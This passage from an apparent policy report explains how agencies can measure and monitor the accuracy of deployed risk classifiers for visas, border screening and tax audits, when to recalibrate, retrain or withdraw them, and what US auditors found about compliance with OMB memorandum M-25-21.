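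An agency that refused visas to low-risk applicants or detained low-risk people at random would harm them and learn nothing. Searching low-risk travellers at random works well, though, because opening a bag takes only a few minutes and immediately shows what is inside.

### Differences between officers

Officers already disagree about borderline applicants, so even without an experiment, lenient officers admit some people whom strict ones would have refused. Analysts used the same kind of variation among judges in the contraction method described earlier, to compare the judges with a model. An agency can also use the variation among its officers to learn how risky borderline applicants are.

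Suppose two officers each receive 10,000 applications, and a computer assigns the applications at random. The strict officer admits 8,500 people, of whom 170 overstay. The lenient officer admits 9,500, of whom 320 overstay. The lenient officer has admitted 1,000 more people and produced 150 more overstays, so the borderline applicants have an overstay rate of about 15%:

risk of borderline cases = (320 − 170) / (9,500 − 8,500) = 15%

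If the classifier had given those people an average risk of 40%, it would have greatly overestimated their risk. The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would also have admitted everyone the strict one did. If the officers also disagree about which people are risky, the extra overstays will not all come from the extra people admitted.

Even with 20,000 applications between the two officers, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. With 1,000 applications each and the same rates, the borderline risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. The method doesn't work for threats that occur in one in 10,000 applications, because the two officers together would receive only about two of them.

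This method doesn't require an agency to admit anyone extra, but it depends on officers treating similar people differently. An agency that cares about fairness will try to make its officers more consistent, and if it succeeds, it will lose the differences that produce the data. It should not preserve the inconsistency just to produce data. It is more defensible to assign applications to officers at random while the differences last, since this doesn't change any officer's standards. The method also gives no information about people whom every officer refuses.

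### Reviewing old files

The least risky method is to have a second officer re-decide a sample of old cases without seeing the first decision. The reviewer can find missing documents, skipped database checks and rules that officers apply inconsistently. If 10% of the files in a sample of 400 contain such an error, the margin of error for that rate is about three percentage points.

High agreement between the two officers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If each approves 95% of applicants, they would agree on about 90% of files even if they decided at random. They may also agree because they make the same mistake.

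A file review cannot measure true risk because the reviewer usually sees only what the first officer saw. The tax agency's 2001 study suggests that examiners can resolve few cases from files alone. Bennett reports that they had three earlier years of returns and outside financial records for each taxpayer, but could accept only 5.5% of returns as accurate without any adjustment or audit.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 review of the Afghan evacuation has the same limit. It found that names, birth dates and document numbers were missing or wrong in some records that officials used for vetting, and concluded that border officers had let in some evacuees without fully vetting them. This was a serious procedural failure, but it does not show how many evacuees were threats, because people with incomplete or incorrect records are not necessarily dangerous.

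A review is much more informative if it adds evidence that did not exist at the time of the decision. The FBI found Waad Alwan's fingerprints on a bomb detonator only after the United States had admitted him. An agency that keeps the fingerprints of both admitted and refused applicants can compare them each year with newly collected ones, so its own decisions do not determine who gets a label. The matches will still miss anyone who left no fingerprints, and people who leave traces may be easier to catch than those who do not.

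### Comparing the methods

No single method measures every kind of error, so an agency has to combine methods according to how common the outcome is and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision for common outcomes | Very rare threats and future intentions | Examiners' time, lost revenue and a burden on honest people |
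| Seeded tests | Sensitivity to the threats in the test | New methods, the base rate and false alarms | Designing realistic cases and keeping them secret |
| Planned exploration | How many refused people are harmless | Anyone the agency will not risk admitting | Harm done by the threats it admits |
| Differences between officers | Risk among borderline cases | People whom all officers treat alike | Unequal treatment while the differences last |
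| Second review of old files | Procedural errors and inconsistent decisions | True risk and mistakes that reviewers share | Reviewers' time |
| New checks on old applicants | Threats among both admitted and refused people | Threats that left no trace | Keeping personal data for years and investigating false matches |

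## When should an agency recalibrate, retrain or withdraw a model?

An agency with reliable outcome data, such as from random audits or seeded tests, still has to decide when a bad result justifies changing the model. Some bad results are due to chance, and replacing a model that works can make decisions worse. If the model has become less accurate, the right fix depends on what went wrong and how much outcome data the agency has.

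### Repeated tests and false alarms

Suppose an agency tests every month whether its classifier's error rate has risen, using the conventional 5% significance level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The quarterly alarm on seeded tests described earlier, which gives a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, has about a 70% chance of giving at least one in ten years.

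The agency could divide the 5% among its tests, but if it plans to monitor indefinitely, the later tests get almost nothing. For example, if each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the twelfth can raise a false alarm only about 0.001% of the time, so it will miss all but the most drastic declines.

Sequential tests avoid this problem because they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. One kind works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each seeded test. If the classifier misses the artificial threat, the money doubles, and if the classifier catches it, the money shrinks to 75% of its previous value. When the true miss rate is 20%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. In a game like this, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, so an agency that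 checks after every test and raises an alarm at $20 has at most that chance of ever raising a false one. If the miss rate is 40% when the betting starts, the money will reach $20 after about 30 tests. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build a general monitor on the same principle.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for the question an agency usually cares about, which is whether errors have risen by enough to matter. Each case has a loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The expected loss in the original test population is R₀, and the running risk is the average expected loss over all cases since deployment. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds R₀ by more than a tolerance ε:

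(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t ≤ R₀ + ε, for every t

The test has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases before deployment, and calculate an upper bound U on R₀.
2. Choose ε, for example five percentage points.
3. As outcomes arrive, calculate a lower bound L on the running risk that is valid at every point in time at once.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever raising an alarm is no higher than a limit the agency chooses. This guarantee holds even if the population keeps changing, and outcomes can arrive late or in batches. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set a tolerance of ten points. The only distortion that consistently harmed the model enough to trigger the alarm was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, although this was arguably the mildest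 distortion to a human eye.

A running average reacts slowly to a late decline. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of seeded threats for two years and then starts to miss 40%. Even with perfect measurement, the running miss rate would take eight months to exceed 25%. After ten good years, it would take more than three years. The gambler has a similar problem after losing nearly all the money during a long good period. An agency can fix this by starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, but if each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a new one starts every quarter, false alarms will still be at least 20 quarters apart on average.

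The agency also has to choose which error rates to monitor. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of fraudulent claims and flags 5% of honest ones. If fraud rises from 10% to 30% of claims, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%, even though the classifier separates the two groups as well as before. Prati and de Faria found that alarms based on the overall error rate gave false alarms after such shifts. An alarm that tracked sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately did not produce excess false alarms.

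### A few true labels and many model-made ones

Full checks are expensive, so an agency may have only a few hundred true labels but thousands of unlabelled files. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both to estimate the error rate. A second model guesses the outcome of every file, and comparing its guesses with the true labels shows how far they distort the estimate.

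Suppose the second model's guesses for 10,000 recent files imply that the classifier was wrong on 13% of them. Officers also fully investigate 400 other files, chosen at random. They find that the classifier was wrong on 40 of these, or 10%, but the second model's guesses imply 48 errors, or 12%. The guesses overstate the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole caseload is 13% − 2% = 11%.

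The 400 true labels alone would give a margin of error of about 2.9 points. If the guesses misjudged the classifier's decision in only 12 of the 400 files, the combined estimate would have a margin of about 1.8 points. Getting that precision from true labels alone would take over 1,000 full checks.

Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into the running-risk test and prove that the limit on false alarms still holds, however bad the second model is. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the monitor detects a real decline, and they show that the method can be slower than using true labels alone if the second model is poor.

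In the experiments, the combined monitor was modestly faster than a monitor that used only the true labels. One experiment added more and more noise to a stream of images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A rival method that used no new labels raised no alarm during the run. In another experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Better labelling models shortened the delay further. These experiments generally allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for an agency that would have to retrain or withdraw a model in response.

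The proof requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases. An agency breaks this condition if it uses only outcomes from people it admitted. In the earlier example, where a foreign bank changed its statements, the classifier wrongly refused many of the bank's customers, and its true error rate over all applicants rose from 8.9% to 28.5%. Suppose the second model also mistakes the new statements for forgeries but is right about everyone else. Its guesses would give an estimated error rate of 8.7%. Labels from admitted applicants would not correct this estimate, because the second model is right about all of them, so the monitor would report a slight improvement. A random sample of all applicants would show that the estimate is about 20 points too low.

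An agency needs some true labels in any case. MAPIE's developers, whose open-source package includes the running-risk test, list this need as a limitation. For rare threats, most of the labels would have to come from seeded tests.

### From a new threshold to withdrawal

An agency can respond to a confirmed decline in five ways, from a small adjustment to removing the model.

| Response | Fault it repairs | Data needed |
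|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Too many or too few flags for the staff available, or for the harm each error does | Current scores to match a workload; outcomes near the threshold to match a target risk |
| Shift the intercept | Predicted risks that are too high or too low on average | Enough representative outcomes to measure the overall rate |
| Refit the intercept and slope | Predicted risks that are also too extreme or too close together | Outcomes across the whole range of scores |
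| Retrain | Features that no longer predict the outcome as they did, so the ranking is worse | A large representative sample, often thousands of cases |
| Withdraw | No version that demonstrably improves on the alternative | None, but the agency needs another way to decide |

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood samples, recommends choosing a repair based on what is wrong with the model and how much data is available. If the model still ranks cases well but its risk estimates are systematically wrong, a small adjustment may be enough. If the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed, the agency may have to re-estimate the features' weights.

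Some analysts choose between these repairs with a series of statistical tests, which *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls a closed testing procedure. They first compare the original model with a fully refitted one and keep the original unless the refitted model fits significantly better. If it does, they try the intercept shift, then the intercept and slope, and stop at the simplest version that fits about as well as the full refit. With few outcomes, the procedure will often keep the original because there is too little data to detect a problem.

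### How to shift an intercept

Suppose a model's predicted risks average 10%, but only 6% of people have the outcome. An intercept shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A quick estimate of the factor comes from the two averages:

1. Average odds predicted: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
2. Average odds observed: 0.06 / 0.94 = 0.064.
3. Factor: 0.064 / 0.111 = 0.57.
4. A score of 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplied by 0.57, these become 0.25, which is a risk of about 20%.

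This correction has the same form as the earlier one for a new base rate, but here it is approximate, because multiplying everyone's odds by 0.57 does not change the average risk by exactly the intended amount. If 200 of 1,000 people had scores of 30% and the other 800 had scores of 5%, the new average would be 6.3%. Reaching exactly 6% would require a factor of 0.54, which turns a score of 30% into 19%. Statistical software finds the exact value by fitting a model in which only the intercept can change. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* used this method.

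To measure a rate of 6% to within one percentage point, the agency needs outcomes for about 2,200 people, roughly 130 of whom would have had the event.

An intercept shift doesn't change the order of people's scores, so it can't repair a poor ranking. It can also make some scores less accurate. Suppose that, of the 60 people with the outcome, 20 were among the 200 in the high group and 40 were among the 800 in the low group. The true risks would be 10% and 5%, so the low group's original scores were correct. The shift would lower them to about 3% and leave the high group's scores at 19%, almost twice its true risk.

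Refitting the slope as well can fix this:

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

With a = −1.90 and b = 0.36, the scores of 30% and 5% become 10% and 5%. A slope b below 1 means that the original scores were too far apart. The order of the scores again stays the same as long as b is positive.

### When a full refit does worse

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared these repairs on US lung-transplant patients. They used transplants from 2007–2009 to build a model that predicts death within a year, then updated it 24 times, once with each quarter's patients from 2010 to 2015. They tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The one-year death rate had fallen from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%.

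The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Refit intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
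| Refit fully on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit fully on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

The full refit on one quarter's data did not improve the Brier score and ranked patients worse than the original model. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers, so the refit mostly learned noise. With eight quarters of data, it did about as well as the intercept shift. Much of the change in these patients was a lower death rate, which an intercept shift can correct. The result might be different if the features had lost their meaning.

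A hospital also could not follow Schnellinger and colleagues' timetable. They updated the model each quarter using data on which of the previous quarter's patients died within a year, but a hospital would have to wait a year for those outcomes. The study shows which repair makes best use of a small sample, but not how well quarterly updates would keep up with real changes.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang similarly found that shifting the intercept was more reliable than fully refitting the model on limited current data when the error was mainly in the average risk. They also found that a more recent model was not necessarily better.

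### The case against frequent updates

Even a simple intercept shift can add noise to decisions about individuals. Suppose the true rate stays at 6% and the agency recalibrates every quarter on 500 outcomes. By chance, the observed rate will usually fall anywhere from 4% to 8%. An applicant with an original score of 30% could therefore get a new score of 14% in one quarter and 25% in another. With a threshold of 20%, the agency would clear the applicant the first time and flag them the second, although neither the applicant nor the true rate had changed.

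Pooling more quarters reduces the noise but makes the sample older. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 survival model whose developers faced this tradeoff and chose to use the latest 2,000 patients. An agency can also set a minimum error that justifies a change. For example, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* suggests updating a model when a measure of ranking worsens by more than 5%.

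Frequent updates also make results hard to compare, as the new cut-offs did for PATTERN's sensitivity. The problem is worse when outcomes take a long time to appear. If an agency needs over three years to notice that missed threats have doubled, as in the earlier example, but replaces its model every year, it will replace each version before it has enough results to judge it. The agency could keep scoring new applicants with a frozen copy of the original model, without acting on those scores, as a fixed point of comparison.

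Long gaps between updates also worsen predictions, but in the lung study the effect was small for simple recalibration. Shifting the intercept every two years instead of every quarter raised the Brier score from 0.113 to 0.114, though calibration worsened somewhat more. For an agency with few outcomes, checking the model yearly and shifting the intercept when the error is clearly larger than chance would produce is more sensible than constant retraining.

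### Retraining on filtered outcomes

Retraining can entrench a mistake if the new data include outcomes only for people the old model accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. A lender has two groups of applicants, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%, and all of them would repay. Its model has a single weight, which can't be negative. Increasing the weight raises the small group's scores and lowers the large group's.

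1. The lender starts with any weight above zero, so it accepts only the small group.
2. Everyone it accepts repays.
3. It retrains on these outcomes, and the best fit is the largest weight allowed.
4. The model is now even more certain that the large group will default, and the lender still has no outcomes to contradict it.

If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and the lender would accept everybody. The population never changes in this example, so the filter alone causes the error. The model is deliberately crude, and a more flexible one might not fail so completely, but the lender would still have no evidence about the people it refuses.

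Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants per round, in which each model's decisions changed applicants' credit scores. Their proposed method came closer to the model a lender would have reached with everyone's outcomes than retraining only on accepted applicants did. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference, because those rounds also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. A standard correction that relies partly on reweighting did much worse, probably because the fixed threshold gave some applicants no chance of acceptance.

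Their own method trains the model for the worst plausible outcomes among refused applicants, and in the simulation it came close to the results with full information. To narrow the plausible range, the lender has to know how sharply risk can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated this difference from a small group accepted at random.

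A different error arises when an agency records every refusal as a confirmed threat. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated this for fraud detection, where nobody verifies the cases a model flags. Later models learned from earlier models' false alarms as if they were real fraud. The false-positive rates measured in validation were close to the true rates at first but drifted away from them, because the validation data contained the same wrong labels. An agency that labels refusals this way could retrain its model, test it properly and approve it even though it had become worse.

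A recent filtered sample can therefore be less useful than an old random one. Suppose that three years ago an agency checked a random sample of applicants without a local sponsor and found that 20% would overstay. The true risk has since fallen to 15%. Last year officers interviewed all 1,000 such applicants and refused the 400 with the least convincing stories.

| Sample of applicants without a sponsor | Overstay rate | Error |
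|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 current applicants (the truth) | 15% | |
| Random sample from three years ago | 20% | 5 points too high |
| The 600 people admitted last year | 5% | 10 points too low |

The error in the old sample depends on how much the world has changed, and the error in the recent sample depends on how well officers choose whom to refuse. If officers had refused everyone who would have overstayed, the recent data would show no risk. A model retrained on that data would treat the lack of a sponsor as harmless. If the agency then dropped the interviews, it would admit the people officers had been stopping.

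*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that this loop disappears if cases enter the training data regardless of the decision. An agency that can't collect a random sample large enough for retraining could still use a smaller one to shift the model's intercept, which requires far fewer outcomes.

### Testing the new version

An agency should test a corrected model on cases that arrived after the ones used to correct it. Otherwise, the agency may be measuring how well the model fits noise in the old data. Schnellinger and colleagues tested their models this way, and their full refit on one quarter's data failed on the next quarter's patients because it had fitted noise.

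The agency can also run both versions on live cases while only the old one affects decisions. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors, which call it shadow deployment. Such checks before release add to the wait for outcomes, and in finance the combined delay can be six months or more.

Only cases where the old and new versions disagree can show which makes fewer errors, so full checks are most useful there. Suppose that, of 10,000 applicants, the old version alone flags 200 and the new version alone flags 100. If the old version still decides, the agency admits the 100 and may discover threats that the new version would have caught. But it refuses the 200, whom the new version would have admitted, and doesn't learn how many were harmless. To find out, it would need to admit a random share of them, where the possible harm is small enough, or investigate them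 more closely.

### Reopening past decisions

Correcting a model helps future applicants but not the people it has already misjudged. An agency can find many of them by rescoring past applicants' files with the corrected model. In the intercept example, with a threshold of 20%, everyone with an old score between 20% and about 30% now falls below the threshold. Those are the decisions to review, because the corrected model would still flag people with higher old scores.

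A review of past decisions should go back only as far as the fault. A decision made in March may have been right at the time if the base rate didn't fall until June. If a data feed broke in June, every later decision that relied on it is suspect. The agency can only tell which decisions were affected if it has kept each applicant's data and score, along with the model version and threshold it used.

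The agency should first review cases where the harm is continuing. A person still in detention has a stronger claim to a quick review than someone whose bag officers searched last year. If someone lost a visa or job, the agency may have to invite a new application, since the applicant's circumstances could have changed.

Mistaken approvals are harder to fix. A corrected model may flag people whom the agency cleared years ago, but a new score alone is poor grounds for revoking someone's clearance or residence. Most flags are wrong when threats are rare, and some of these people have since built lives around the original decision. The new score can justify a fresh check of the records, but the agency should act only on what that check finds.

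### Expiry dates and fallbacks

An agency that relies on alarms keeps using a model until someone shows that it has declined. When there are few outcomes, the evidence may never be strong enough, and the model can stay in use for years by default. The agency can reverse the burden of proof by setting an expiry date when it deploys the model. After that date, staff may use the model only if recent evidence shows that it still meets a stated standard.

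Suppose the standard is a sensitivity of at least 70% on seeded tests. If the classifier catches 40 of 50 artificial threats, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error from about 69% to 91%. Because that range includes 70%, the result wouldn't trigger an alarm, which requires evidence that sensitivity is below 70%, or qualify the model for renewal, which requires evidence that it is above 70%. If the classifier caught 160 of 200, the margin would run from about 74% to 86%, and the agency could renew it.

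The agency has to choose a model's expiry date and the evidence required for renewal together. If outcomes take seven years to surface, a two-year expiry date makes sense only if renewal depends on seeded tests, random audits or other evidence available within two years. If no such evidence is possible, the agency should know this before it deploys the model.

It also needs a fallback that staff can use on the day the model expires. Without one, managers will be under pressure to extend the date. A border post could search travellers at random, and a visa office could return to an older model or a short list of written rules. Where possible, the fallback should have to meet the same standard of evidence, because officers working without a model also make mistakes, and a bad fallback could do more harm than a model that has lost some accuracy. The agency also needs to budget for a replacement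 or a fallback when it first deploys the model. Otherwise a newer version may go unused, as two replacement reoffending scores did in England and Wales.

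## What do governments require, and what have auditors found?

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. It gave federal agencies a year to document safeguards for their most consequential uses of AI or stop those uses. OMB sets rules for the whole executive branch, so the memorandum covers border officers, prison authorities and tax auditors. But an agency can meet most of the requirements without finding out whether a classifier is still accurate.

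### What M-25-21 requires

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, predictions of reoffending, detection of benefit fraud and screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official who disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing.

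The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Quiet Skies, which chose air passengers by written rules, would probably not have counted as AI. PATTERN, the prison tool, probably would, because its developers derived its points from data and the definition doesn't exempt simple systems.

For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and collect feedback. Monitoring means testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a testing frequency, or require agencies to collect true outcomes.

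A pilot is exempt from these duties if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but must renew the waiver every year and normally publish a summary of the reasons.

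Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. Other policies govern those systems. The classifiers whose predictions take the longest to check against real outcomes, such as any used to find spies, are therefore among the least likely to fall under these rules.

### Can an agency comply when outcomes are late?

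An agency can carry out most of these duties on time even if it won't learn the outcomes for years. The table gives examples of how it could do so and what it still wouldn't know.

| Duty | What the agency can do now | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Score old cases with known outcomes and run seeded tests | How new kinds of threat will behave |
| Assess likely effects | Estimate the harm of each error and set dates for reassessment | Whether the expected benefits appeared |
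| Monitor performance | Check data feeds daily and repeat the seeded tests | How many real threats get through |
| Provide human oversight | Let officers overrule the classifier and switch it off if a feed breaks | Which threats it cleared without any officer looking |
| Offer appeals | Correct the wrongful refusals that people contest | Wrongful approvals, and refusals that nobody contests |
| Collect feedback | Ask applicants and officers about errors | Mistakes that benefit the person who noticed them |

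The one-year deadline was too short for most real security outcomes to appear. In the fictional visa system, which misses 20 threats a year, only about one of the first year's 20 would have been discovered by the end of that year, so an agency that relied on such cases would have had almost nothing to report.

An agency could also comply fully with the monitoring duty as worded by comparing each month's files with last year's, because that monitoring is designed to detect changes in the data. Such comparisons miss people who have learned to make their files look ordinary, so the classifier could stop catching them while the agency still complied. The words "where feasible" would also let an agency argue that it can't collect outcomes, even when it could run seeded tests instead.

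The memorandum also requires agencies to schedule reassessments and to set rules for reassessing a system after a significant modification. An agency that buys access to a vendor's model can't follow those rules if the vendor updates the model without notice.

Under the memorandum, an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards, and an inspector can quickly check whether they are in place. The agency must also have a plan to suspend a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is. Only this second requirement depends on accuracy, and it may never take effect if the agency sets no figure or sets one that can be tested only against real outcomes.

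### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had longer to prepare than the year the memorandum gave them, because the Biden administration had issued similar rules in March 2024. Even so, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which reports on inquiries to 28 agencies, found uneven results:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
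- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

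Waivers turned out to be rare. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, had objected to a draft of the Biden rules because it thought agencies would meet the "unacceptable impediment" test too easily and the public would not find out about the waivers. M-25-21 partly addresses that objection by requiring public summaries. But an agency doesn't need a waiver if it can reclassify a use as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools. One of the few waivers that FedScoop found was for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

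Reclassification can be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for detaining anyone, and documenting such tools leaves an agency less time for the ones that matter. But outsiders need the reason for each change, and the homeland security department did not always give one.

### The homeland security inventory

US agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its 2025 list in January 2026, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law-enforcement uses that the department rated as high-impact. FedScoop reported that DHS also listed many systems that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) presumes to be high-impact but that officials have decided are not.

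DHS published a revised list in July, more than three months after the deadline. A partial government shutdown that spring, which left DHS with limited staff for more than 50 days, may explain some of the delay. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes relevant to monitoring.

| System | Change in July 2026 | Reason or information given |
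|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | No longer high-impact | None, and the agency erased its earlier entries on risk management |
| Consular database search with facial recognition, used in screening visa applications | No longer high-impact | Works as an advanced search, so it is not a principal basis for any decision |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licence-plate reader | Back to a pilot, though in operation since September 2025 | None, and ICE removed the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress" |
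| Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine" screening tool | Now high-impact | Risk-management details added, but appeals marked "not applicable" |
| ICE's "Hurricane Score" | Retired | Outside experts could only guess |

The licence-plate entry shows how little a public list can reveal about monitoring. In January readers could see that ICE had not finished its safeguards, but in July they could not tell whether ICE had completed them, abandoned them or decided that a pilot didn't need them. It is also doubtful that a system that has been operating for most of a year qualifies for an exemption meant for small, short trials.

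The Hurricane Score most resembles the classifiers described in earlier sections of any system in the inventory. Starting in February 2019, it rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she guessed it hadn't helped ICE as intended.

ICE could have told people more about how accurate its scores were. It knows the same day when someone misses an appointment, so it didn't have to wait years for outcomes, as a counterterrorism office does. It would still have needed to account for any effect of supervising people with high scores more closely.

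Other inconsistencies also make the list less reliable. ICE had been using its translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. In an earlier review, GAO found that the department didn't verify its entries, and that one of two cybersecurity systems listed as AI was not AI. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The missing explanations support that criticism, but they don't show whether any of the systems is inaccurate.

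### Does human review make a system low-impact?

Much of the dispute is about the words "principal basis". In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that DHS avoids classifying systems as high-impact by pointing out that a person reviews the AI's output. Her main example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS says the tower merely reports an object it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

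Her argument is stronger than it first appears, because reviewing alerts uncovers false alarms but not missed detections. Suppose 100 people pass a tower, which detects 80 of them and raises 50 false alarms about animals. Agents who check all 130 alerts will find the 50 false alarms but none of the 20 people the tower missed. If the tower later misses 40 of 100 people, the agents will receive 20 fewer alerts and may conclude that the area has become quieter.

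DHS has classified the Hurricane Score and the licence-plate reader as high-impact, so Froude overstates when she writes that it has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. The memorandum partly supports each side. Under its terms, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, but AI can also feed into a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

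Measuring how often the output changes the decision could settle such a case. An agency could have officers decide a random sample of files before they see the score, then let them reconsider. If they changed 30% of their decisions to match the score, it would be hard to argue that the score was only background information. This test wouldn't work for the tower, because without an alert the agents have no decision to make.

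### The tax agency's missing documents

In 2026, the tax inspector general, TIGTA, examined five high-impact AI uses at the IRS, all of which help the agency choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication, reports that two had no documented impact assessment and that the other three had assessments written under the earlier rules. Only one had records of data quality tests.

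IRS staff said they had checked the data for all five systems but had not kept consistent records. Without a record of how many fields were blank in 2024, someone trying to explain a change in accuracy in 2026 can't tell whether blanks have become more common. The five systems also draw on a data warehouse, although the guidance for staff on its web page is not to use it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. If the warehouse lags behind its sources, a taxpayer who has just corrected a return could look as if they hadn't.

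The audit covered documentation, so it doesn't show that any of the five systems selects the wrong people. Five cases also can't establish a failure rate for the 225 AI uses in the agency's inventory. The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations, adopted a standard process for checking data in July 2026, and promised to finish the impact assessments by November. IRS managers said the Treasury Department still hadn't sent them guidance on implementing M-25-21, fifteen months after the memo was issued.

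The IRS is unusually well placed to do more than paperwork, because it could test each system against the results of its random audits. Its AI policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, and a reviewer could ask for that test.

### What the US standards institute found

Federal guidance contains no settled method for monitoring a deployed system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for one in 2025. It held three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

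The report divides monitoring into six categories. Accuracy decay falls mainly under "functionality", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. The others are reliable service, human factors, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the difficulties and how often to monitor among the open questions. They also report that practitioners repeatedly called for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking.

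They focus mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images, but consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning. Some of the problems they describe are smaller for a visa classifier. For example, a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, while most risk classifiers always give the same file the same score. But nobody can see that an applicant's risk score is wrong, the way users often can with a chatbot's answer.

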